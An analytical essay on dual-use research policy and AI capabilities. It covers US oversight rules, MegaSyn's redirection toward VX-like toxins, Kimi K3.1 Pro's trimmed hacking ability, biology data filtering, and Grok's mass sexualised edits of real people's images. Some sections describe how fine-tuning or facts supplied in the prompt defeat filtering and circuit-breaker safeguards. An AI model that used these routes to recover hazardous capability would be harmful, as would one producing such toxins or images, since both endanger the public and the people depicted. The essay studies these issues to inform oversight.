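The journals asked a federal advisory board whether to publish. In December 2011 it voted unanimously that they should publish only after removing the details needed to repeat the experiments. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains that the board did not think the benefits for vaccines, treatments and the monitoring of wild birds justified the security risk.

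Removing details was an attempt to separate the general warning, that bird flu might adapt to mammals, from the information an attacker would want. But anyone monitoring birds for dangerous mutations needs the same information to know which mutations to look for. In March 2012 the board reversed its advice after seeing revised papers, and both journals published them in full.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

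The White House issued a policy on "dual use research of concern" on 29 March 2012, in the middle of the dispute (Holtcamp 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*). ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a government web page, defines this as life sciences research that, as far as scientists currently know, can be "reasonably anticipated" to yield knowledge or tools that "could be directly misapplied". The misuse must also pose a "significant threat" with wide effects, for example on public health, agriculture or national security.

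Only one of the three phrases matches one of the four tests closely. The others replace a test with a different question.

| Phrase | Nearest test | How they compare |
|---|---|---|
| "Reasonably anticipated" | Purpose | Asks what experts expect the work to produce, not what the scientist wants |
| "Directly misapplied" | Ease | Close match |
| "Significant threat" | Use share | Asks how bad misuse would be, not how common it is |

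The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) later defined an outcome as "reasonably anticipated" if scientists with relevant expertise would expect it to occur with a "non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident that it will occur, but an outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count.

This expectation applies to what the research will provide, while the misuse only has to be possible, since the knowledge "could be" misapplied. That wording partly answers the complaint in *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* that nobody can predict how a finding may be misused without extraordinary insight into the minds of malicious people. A reviewer has to predict what the experiment will produce, which is a scientific question, and then consider what a malicious person could do with the result.

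"Directly misapplied" limits how much further work the misuse may need. The 2024 policy made this limit clearer by replacing "directly" with "no, or only minor, modification", which is very close to the wording of the EU's ban on fake nudes and to the definition of a core affordance. Whether an experiment meets the test can still depend on whether the reviewer examines its product or the knowledge it produced. The mousepox virus itself was useless against people, and applying the finding to a human virus would have been a substantial project. But the idea behind the virus was easier to transfer, and the definition of dual-use research covers knowledge as well as products.

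Judging dual-use research by the share of it that is misused would be nearly useless. Almost no biologists misuse their work, but a single engineered outbreak could kill more people than all the harmless experiments in a field could save. The definition of foreseeable misuse therefore includes cases that are very rare but very harmful.

Separability is not part of the definition, but reviewers consider it afterwards, when they decide what to do. They can ask for a weaker strain, better security or a plan for communicating the results, and if none of these is enough, they can recommend stopping the project.

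### US policy from 2024 to 2026

The 2024 policy combined several earlier ones and created two categories. Research fell into the first if it used a listed microbe or toxin, was likely to produce one of nine outcomes (mostly derived from the Fink classes), and met the definition of concern. The second covered pathogens that could cause a pandemic, including any that an experiment might create from a less dangerous one. Biosafety Now's *New USG DURC policy*, a commentary by campaigners for stricter rules, welcomed the principle that an experiment's outcome matters more than its starting point.

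The policy also covered experiments that produced a listed outcome, even if nobody had expected it. A review before the experiment would probably not have caught the mousepox result, so scientists had to reassess their work as it went on.

These rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and told agencies to revise or replace the 2024 policy. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property, which can be harmless in routine laboratory work. The order used "dangerous" for research that makes a disease-causing agent more harmful or more transmissible and could have significant consequences for society. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the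 order's list of covered activities resembled the outcomes in the earlier policies.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bars federal money for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. "Seeks" applies to the H5N1 studies and "achieves" to mousepox. If a project merely could produce such an outcome, an independent board must first check that it does not fall under the ban.

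The new policy makes two changes that matter for judging capabilities. It replaces the list of microbes with an assessment of risk, and its central definition no longer mentions misapplication, so a laboratory accident can be the only danger. Imperiale and Casadevall observed in 2015 that the debate was moving from biosecurity, which concerns deliberate misuse, to biosafety, which concerns accidents. The ease test matters much less for accidents, because a skilled virologist could accidentally release a dangerous virus that no one less skilled could make.

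The scientist's aim still has some influence, because reviewers count it as a benefit. Under the policy, they weigh a project's possible contribution to medical countermeasures against its dangers. The policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products.

The policy gave agencies until 18 October 2026 to set up the board and until 17 November to issue guidance. Research institutions have until 16 January 2027 to appoint their own reviewers. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps projects already flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until the agency has set its own requirements.

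### A drug-discovery model with one preference reversed

Perhaps the clearest case of a harmful use built from the same parts as the useful one involved software rather than a microbe. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company, has software called MegaSyn that proposes new molecules and scores them with models that predict their effects. It normally scores a molecule higher for acting on the intended target and lower for predicted toxicity.

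In 2020 a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited the company to speak about how someone might misuse such tools. Its scientists had never considered the question. They had the software reward toxicity instead of penalising it, and steered it towards compounds like the nerve agent VX.

*Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins, 2022) reported that MegaSyn proposed 40,000 molecules above the researchers' chosen threshold in less than six hours. These included VX and other known chemical weapons, although none of them were in the training data. The software predicted that many of the new molecules would be more toxic than VX. Fabio Urbina said the exercise "wasn't any different from something we had done before", according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.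 The company had already used MegaSyn to look for brain-disease treatments that act on the same target in the body as VX.

The software itself does badly on the separability test, because a drug company needs to predict toxicity in order to avoid it. Deleting the toxicity model would make the medicines worse, and improving it would also help a poisoner. The result of the ease test is less clear. The run took only a little programming and an ordinary computer, but the people who did it had designed the software. Ekins and his co-authors point out that similar software is freely available, which helps a stranger who has some of the same skills.

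The experiment did not show that anyone could make a new weapon this way. Nobody synthesised or tested any of the molecules, and the company did not check whether a chemist could make them. The toxicity figures were predictions, which may be inaccurate for unfamiliar compounds. Finding VX again suggests that the search was moving toward toxic compounds, but it gives an attacker nothing new, since VX is already in public databases.

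Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biological weapons specialist at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes repeatedly found that what seemed possible in theory failed in practice. She thought regulation could be premature without evidence that the technology helps people make weapons. Her objection concerns marginal risk, which trials of AI assistance for novices measure more directly. It does not affect the narrower finding that the useful search and the harmful one differed mainly in how the software scored its results.

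The company's scientists suggested screening users and offering such tools only through an online service that limits what the tools return. That would separate harmful uses from legitimate ones at the point of access, as long as people could not run their own copy. Ekins has since asked whether the paper should have been published at all, even though the scientists had already removed some details and the journal's editor and reviewers cut more.

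None of the US policies on dual-use biology would have required a review of this work, because it involved designing synthetic chemicals on a computer. Even for microbes, the 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country or entity of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create the designed organism. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group to monitor AI in biology.

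### Lists, vague rules and a very broad label

A list of dangerous microbes can cover only the dangers people thought of when writing it. The list in the 2012 policy did not include mousepox, the case that started the debate. The 2024 policy acknowledged that no set of guidelines "can anticipate every possible situation" and asked scientists to watch for risky work it did not cover.

The best defence of lists is that a laboratory can tell whether its work is on one. The US government has now dropped its list, and SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the new wording is too vague. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy defines several categories of research so broadly that shutting down the work in them would weaken the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's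 *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

But the older rules were not clear either. In *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) analysed a two-day workshop in October 2024 where 45 biosafety officers, researchers and compliance staff discussed the 2024 policy. Participants supported its goals but found its key terms unclear, and one worried that two institutions would interpret the same rules differently.

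Another complaint is that "dual use" describes nearly everything. Most knowledge about how a disease works could help somebody spread it. Imperiale and Casadevall argue that the label has failed to identify the research that needs extra scrutiny. Defenders can answer that "of concern" narrows it, because the threat has to be significant and the misuse direct. That is a fair reading of the definition, but experts still disagree widely about what it covers. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) showed experienced reviewers the definition and asked what share of current synthetic biology had the potential to meet it. The answers ranged from 3% to 100%.

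*Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* criticises judging pieces of research individually. Turning a published result into a weapon takes skills and organisation that no paper contains, so a reviewer who looks only at the paper will tend to overestimate the danger. This is a serious problem for estimates of marginal risk. A defender of individual review might reply that a funder has to decide about one project at a time, and that waiting to see whether somebody overcomes the remaining barriers is a poor way to handle a pandemic virus.

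Whether the rules apply also depends on federal funding. *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity* reports that government now provides less than half of life sciences funding, and cites a pharmaceutical company that paid for constructing horsepox, another relative of smallpox.

### Do reviewers agree about the same project?

Greene and colleagues tested this with 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students. They used four projects from iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer organisms. Each project had raised some concern in the past, but none involved a listed microbe or outcome. Participants read a summary, worked through questions adapted from official guidance, and rated the overall risk from 1 to 5.

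For two of the projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five points. Experts varied as much as students did. The experts also chose which of eight precautions to recommend, such as more training or stopping the project. Two experts reviewing the same project agreed on about 60% of these choices, compared with about 58% for two people choosing at random at the experts' average rate of about 2.4 precautions out of eight.

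One project closely resembled the mousepox study. A team had altered a fungus to kill cockroaches more effectively, partly by helping it evade the insects' immune defences. The competition's organisers later treated it as a near miss and introduced new rules. Yet it received the lowest average risk rating of the four, and none of the experts wanted to stop it. They may have been right, since a cockroach fungus is very different from a human disease, but their ratings show that a reviewer's concern depends on more than the class of experiment.

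These figures probably exaggerate disagreement in real reviews. The participants worked alone and couldn't question the scientists, whereas US institutions use panels of at least five people. The researchers had also chosen borderline projects, and clearly safe or clearly dangerous work would presumably have produced more agreement. Only 8 to 11 experts rated each project.

However, whether a panel seriously challenges a project can depend partly on who happens to be on it. Of the eight experts who assessed a project to use insects to spread protective viruses among crops, two would have stopped it. If a quarter of all experts hold that view, a random panel of five has a 24% chance of including none of them.

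Critics suspect that reviews seldom stop an experiment. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) complained that the federal panel created under a 2017 policy examined only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. A high approval rate could mean that the panel was lax, that scientists had already dropped their riskiest plans, or that most of the work was safe.

Greene and colleagues suggest that reviewers consider a project privately, then each share their initial thoughts before any discussion, which makes it harder for confident members to dominate. They also want each reviewer to state what could be harmed and how. Two reviewers may both give a project a 4, one because of a possible theft and the other because of a possible leak, and those risks would need different precautions.

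## Experiments that remove a capability or measure what it adds

Researchers can sometimes test an AI model, whereas the biosafety reviewers who disagreed about the same project had only a written description of it. In a removal experiment, developers try to remove a harmful use from a model and check whether the valued uses remain, which puts the separability test into practice. In an uplift trial, researchers compare people who have a model with people who don't, on a task that stands in for the harm. The difference in performance between the groups, called the uplift, is evidence about both ease and marginal risk.

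### Removing attack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. Moonshot can't recall the model once people have downloaded it. Baptista (2026) reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that the announcement came amid fears that increasingly autonomous AI could accelerate hacking. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would not add to what freely available models could already do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

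| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro with the attack material left in | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| V4.1-Flash, a rival open model from DeepSeek | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, removing about a tenth of its successes. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. It scored 48 points higher than K3, and the uncut version scored 57 points higher, so most of the improvement did not depend on the attack material. It probably came from training in ordinary programming. A model that can follow how a program handles unexpected input, run it, read the errors and try again can use those skills to repair a flaw or to exploit it.

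The released model seems to have kept the valued skill, coding. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. But Constantin does not give the uncut version's coding score, which is needed to measure how much the cuts reduced coding ability. The cuts may also have made the model less useful to security staff, who write working exploits to show their employers that a flaw is serious.

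The experiment is a weak test of how much hacking ability Moonshot could have removed. The company wanted to make the model worse at hacking, which is a smaller aim than making it unable to hack. It may also have started late. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that the new model shares K3's base and differs mainly in post-training, the stage after initial training on a huge body of text. If so, the base had probably already been trained on a good deal of text about cyberattacks.

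K3 was still fairly poor at hacking. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes tested it on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a given vulnerability into a complete exploit, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, as Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Until Moonshot trained it further, K3 could do little with any material about attacks in its training data.

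### Filtering biology out of the training text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about hazardous biology before training began. They trained several small language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on the filtered text. Their software searched each document for suspicious terms from a list. The stricter filter deleted every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total. The milder filter used a second program to check some of the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones.

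The researchers then tested the models on harmless questions about dual-use biology that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Many of the questions could be guessed without knowing the biology, since always picking the longest answer would get 46% of the original set right. The researchers therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and there the filtered models did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, the filtered models performed about as well as the unfiltered model.

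To test whether the removal would last, O'Brien and colleagues tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of text. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific writing. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety methods, explains that such safeguards may only train the model to refuse, without removing the knowledge.

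Ten thousand steps is still a modest obstacle. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can run a hundred steps can usually run several thousand. They think good training material would be harder to get. The public benchmark and datasets they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise.

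A simpler attack is to give the model the missing information. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models answered well. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself, but it would add less, because a person with the same tool could find them too. Another safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous subjects, and it prevented the model from using the passage. But it stopped working after the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles, and none of the defences they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

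*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) improves on this method by removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. The models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to preserve the rest of biology. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored near chance on medical licensing questions. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in general biology and no measurably worse in other subjects.

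Restoring the medical knowledge to the filtered models took 13 times as much text as restoring it to a model treated with unlearning, a technique for erasing knowledge from a finished model. The filtered models were also easier to train to refuse medical questions. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can recognise these questions without medical knowledge because it only has to detect that the words are unfamiliar.

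Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in 2025, was trained on DNA sequences. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi and colleagues (2025) report that its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes (which include animals and plants) out of the training data but kept viruses that infect bacteria. The model performed poorly on the excluded viruses and well on much of the rest of biology. The exclusion was not very durable, because Black and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, recovered part of the missing ability by fine-tuning the model on viral genomes. Virologists with good reasons to study the excluded viruses have to fine-tune the model too or use another tool.

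| Model | What the developers removed | What the model lost | How durable the removal was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Material related to cyberattacks | About a tenth of its successes at exploiting flaws | No published test |
| O'Brien and colleagues' models | Documents on hazardous biology | Nearly all the knowledge tested | Resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, but failed if the prompt supplied the facts |
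| Rathi and Radford's models | Medical words and phrases | Nearly all the medical knowledge tested, and a little biology | About 13 times that of unlearning |
| Evo 2 | Genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Most of its ability with those viruses | Fine-tuning restored part of it |

### Does narrow knowledge separate more easily than general skill?

The four cases fit the idea that developers can remove knowledge more easily than a general skill. Filtered models lacked facts about viruses, while Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its ability to hack. The knowledge may not need to be narrow, since filtering also removed medicine, an enormous subject, very well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

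O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from propensities, such as a tendency to write abuse or comply with harmful requests. Other teams had filtered toxic text out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. A model can learn to write insults from almost any text because doing so takes no special information, but it can't work out which mutations appeared in a particular experiment unless some document reports them.

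Exploiting software is a skill rather than a set of facts or a propensity, but the same reasoning applies. The outcome seems to depend on whether the model can rebuild the capability from the material that remains. Programming courses, bug reports and repaired code contain most of what a model needs to attack software, and developers want to keep all of these. Models can rebuild even some knowledge this way. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from stray phrases in English documents after its developers had excluded French documents.

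The comparison has serious weaknesses. K3 has about 400 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and Moonshot probably removed material at a later stage of training than *Deep Ignorance* did. Moonshot's model was tested on exploiting a flaw, while the biology models only had to answer questions. A model that fails a quiz about viruses might still help somebody plan an experiment. A fairer test would remove both kinds of material from the same model at the same stage, then give it practical tasks in both subjects.

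For now, exploiting software looks like a core affordance of a strong coding model. Hazardous virology looks more separable from a general assistant, because most of the assistant's users would never notice the loss. It would be less separable from a model that virologists use, since they value the facts that the filter deletes.

### The trade-off between misuse and use

Removing a capability also takes it away from people who mean no harm. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this the misuse-use trade-off. They argue that restricting a capability is warranted when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and the restriction can be targeted. They worry that a blunt restriction may reduce legitimate use more than misuse.

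Suppose people send a model a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a restriction blocks 90% of the harmful requests and 5% of the rest. The restriction prevents 90 misuses but also blocks almost 50,000 harmless requests, or about 555 for each misuse prevented. That tradeoff is terrible if the misuse is a rude email, but it could be very good if the misuse might help start an epidemic.

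Better tools can reduce how much useful capability is lost in preventing misuse. Rathi and Radford varied the strictness of their filters, removing between 3% and 50% of the training text, and compared how much medicine and how much biology each model lost. For the same loss of medicine, models lost less biology when the filter deleted words instead of whole documents. With the same million requests, a finer filter that blocked 1% of the harmless ones instead of 5% would reduce the loss to about 111 valued uses for each misuse prevented.

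Access rules can also reduce what trusted users lose when hazardous knowledge is removed from a model. O'Brien and colleagues note that a company running its own model could train it without the hazardous facts and let trusted users connect it to a database that contains them. This relies on the filtered model's ability to use information it is given, which is a weakness in an open release. Developers have also restricted access to models that are good at hacking. Neither arrangement works once strangers have their own copy of the model, since they can connect it to any database.

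### An uplift trial in a real laboratory

Removal experiments measure what a model can do, but not whether a person could cause harm with its help. Urbina and colleagues left this question open because nobody tried to make their toxic molecules. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, with 153 volunteers who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

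The volunteers worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their tasks used a harmless virus to model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. The volunteers who had AI models could use the best ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous biology turned off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

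The main measure was whether a volunteer completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 volunteers with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, meaning chance could easily have produced it.

Other measures were slightly more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a gap just short of statistical significance. The people with models also got further through the procedures, with a higher share reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Yet both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Perhaps it is easier to learn what healthy cells look like from a video than from a description.

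### What a null result can and cannot show

Hong and colleagues found no significant difference, but a model could still have an effect. Their 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, lies between a model cutting a novice's chance of finishing to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be and multiplying it by 2.6. The trial is good evidence against a tenfold increase for similar novices using similar models, but it can't rule out a doubling.

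The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. The researchers had assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would complete the core tasks. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. After the trial, the researchers combined results from all the tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

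The results also apply to a particular time. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by staff at the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, examined what went wrong in the DNA task. Before any laboratory work, volunteers had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, a step done on a computer that requires no manual skill. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as choosing correctly, but many had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones.

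Rodriguez and colleagues checked laboratory notebooks and found that only 29 people had used a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, so the success rate for the manual part was up to 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original count. The models often gave wrong advice about which pieces to use, and the 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. This suggests that newer models would help more, although the 29 may also have been the more able volunteers.

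Several members of the SecureBio team had already argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) that inexperience is a weak barrier and that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher. It also supports the sceptics who point to failed weapons programmes, because over nine in ten volunteers could not complete the core tasks even in a fully equipped laboratory.

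Novices gain far more from models when they can do the whole task on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology questions and coding problems. With models, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone, and they beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts had also answered. The experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the time limit may explain some of their disadvantage. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

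Both studies used models from 2025, so the difference between their results comes mostly from the task. An assessor with only the screen results would probably overestimate what a novice could do in a laboratory. Turner's (2026) *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* is about this gap between what evaluations measure and an estimate of real risk. Because of this gap, high benchmark scores from a newer model can't establish how much it would help a novice in a laboratory. SecureBio tested OpenAI's newest model before its release in November 2026 and found it highly capable on biology benchmarks, but without a distinct step change from earlier models, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). A new laboratory trial would be better evidence than either the benchmarks or the reanalysis.

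Hong's trial also shows very little about experts, because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Experts might gain more from a model than novices do, because they can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions, but they also need less help. The trial does not show whether a novice could set up a laboratory and obtain the materials, since the researchers supplied both. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of worst-case risk.

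Finally, a trial with the filters turned off measures the model, not the product that most people use. SecureBio found that every version of GPT-6.2 Astra with full safeguards refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. Safeguards had been less of an obstacle in 2025, when about 90% of the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study reported little difficulty getting dual-use information.

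### Low marginal risk from a core affordance

If a town already has five shops that sell lock picks, a sixth adds few burglaries, so its marginal risk is low. But burglary is still a core affordance of every pick it sells.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out how to assess the marginal risk of open-weight models. The assessor specifies a threat, then asks how much of it already exists without the model and which defences are already in place. The assessor then examines the evidence that the model adds to the risk, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions behind each answer. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found it mostly insufficient to establish the marginal risk.

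Kimi K3.1 Pro exploits 81% of the flaws in Moonshot's test, but anyone who could download it could also download DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which exploits 85.7%. On this measure, Kimi's release gave attackers almost nothing new, even though hacking looks like one of its core affordances. Without the cuts, Kimi would have scored 90.5%. Because attackers can choose the best open model available, the cuts lowered the best score they could get from 90.5% to 85.7%, which is about half the drop in Kimi's own score.

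The weakness of marginal risk is that it depends on the starting point. If every developer releases a model slightly better than the last, each release adds little risk, but the total can still become large. Moonshot's models went from 33% to 81% in about three months. Each developer can also excuse its own release by citing the models others have already released. An assessor can reduce both problems by comparing a new model with the tools available on a fixed earlier date as well as with its current rivals.

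A trial's result also depends on what the comparison group can use. Hong's internet group had no AI, so the trial measured what language models add to ordinary websites. To measure a new model's marginal risk, a trial would have to give the comparison group the older models that people can already use. Five people in Hong's trial completed the core tasks with only the internet, so the risk without AI is above zero. The researchers estimate that models raise the chance of finishing the core tasks by about a third. If that is right, about nine novices in 100 would finish instead of about seven.

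Existing tools may also make withholding a new one less effective. Some developers publish a paper about a biological design tool but keep the tool private to prevent misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute has built a test of whether coding agents can recreate such tools from limited public information, described in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). If they can, withholding the tool does little to prevent misuse, and the marginal risk of releasing it is lower than it appears. Part of the risk would then come from the coding agent, whose developer may never have considered biology.

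## Image generators: measuring how much of the use is harmful

The use-share test measures what people actually do with a model, whereas a laboratory trial can show what they could do with it. The test requires a sample of ordinary use, including harmless use, and companies rarely release one. xAI's chatbot Grok was an exception because its account on the social network X published the images users requested. When people began using Grok to undress strangers in images in December 2025, outside researchers could collect and count the results.

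### From the edit button to the restrictions

In August 2025, xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" that let people make adult content, including full nudity, on Grok's website, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European nonprofit AI Forensics. An "edit image" button for altering pictures on X followed in late December, as Fatimah reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (2026). Users could also reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to put the person in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly.

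*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, dates the surge in Grok's image posts from 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then until 8 January, about fourteen times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days.

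Some of the people in the photographs were children. On 1 January the Grok account wrote that there were "isolated cases" in which users had obtained images of minors in minimal clothing, according to CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors*. This was the chatbot's automatic reply to a user, so it is poor evidence of what xAI knew, though news coverage and campaigners treated it as an admission by the company. When CBS News asked xAI for comment, the company answered "Legacy Media Lies". X's safety team responded officially on 3 January, blaming users for their prompts and threatening to suspend their accounts, as Ars Technica reported in *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026).

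X then restricted the feature in two steps. On 8 or 9 January (sources differ), it limited image generation on X to paying users, although The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* reported that other users could still edit images. On 14 January, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reported that X also began blocking users from generating such images in places where they are illegal.

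### Three counts and three definitions

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning group, took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. The Star reports that an OpenAI model scored each image for sexual content and apparent age, and people then checked those it flagged as showing children. The sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, of which 101 appeared to show children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. These figures scale up to about 3 million sexualised images in the full total, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

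AI Forensics used an earlier set of 20,000 images. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) had a Google model judge whether each image showed a person in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini, and checked 100 by hand. Conger and colleagues used two AI models on a much larger set and reviewed a selection by hand.

| Who counted | Images examined | Dates | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
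| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |

Much of the gap comes from definitions. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the images with people in minimal attire showed women, so women in minimal attire made up about 43% of all the images, close to the newspaper's 41%. CCDH's broader definition included sexual poses and anyone in swimwear or underwear, as Engadget pointed out in *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

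None of these figures is the share of images that harmed somebody, because the researchers could not measure consent. A user might have asked for a picture of herself in a bikini, or of a woman who does not exist. Bouchaud found that 95% of messages mentioning Grok were replies, nearly all of them to other people's posts. This suggests that few users were editing their own photographs, but the figure also includes ordinary questions to Grok. The harmful share could also be larger than the sexualised share, since Bouchaud found Nazi and Islamic State propaganda in the sample.

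Estimates of the hourly rate vary more. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The newspaper's total equals about 8,300 an hour and CCDH's about 11,400. In ten minutes of public requests on 2 January, Reuters counted only 102 attempts to put people in bikinis, or about 600 an hour. That count covered one kind of request early in the surge.

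Readers may also distrust CCDH and AI Forensics, which both campaign for regulation. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on X. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending when CCDH published its Grok estimate. AI Forensics takes money from foundations such as Open Society. But a newspaper with its own data and a narrower definition still found that sexualised images of women alone made up at least two-fifths of Grok's output, so it is hard to dismiss the result as campaigners' exaggeration. All three organisations relied on AI models to classify most of the images, however, and could share some errors.

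### Whether the cases involving children were isolated

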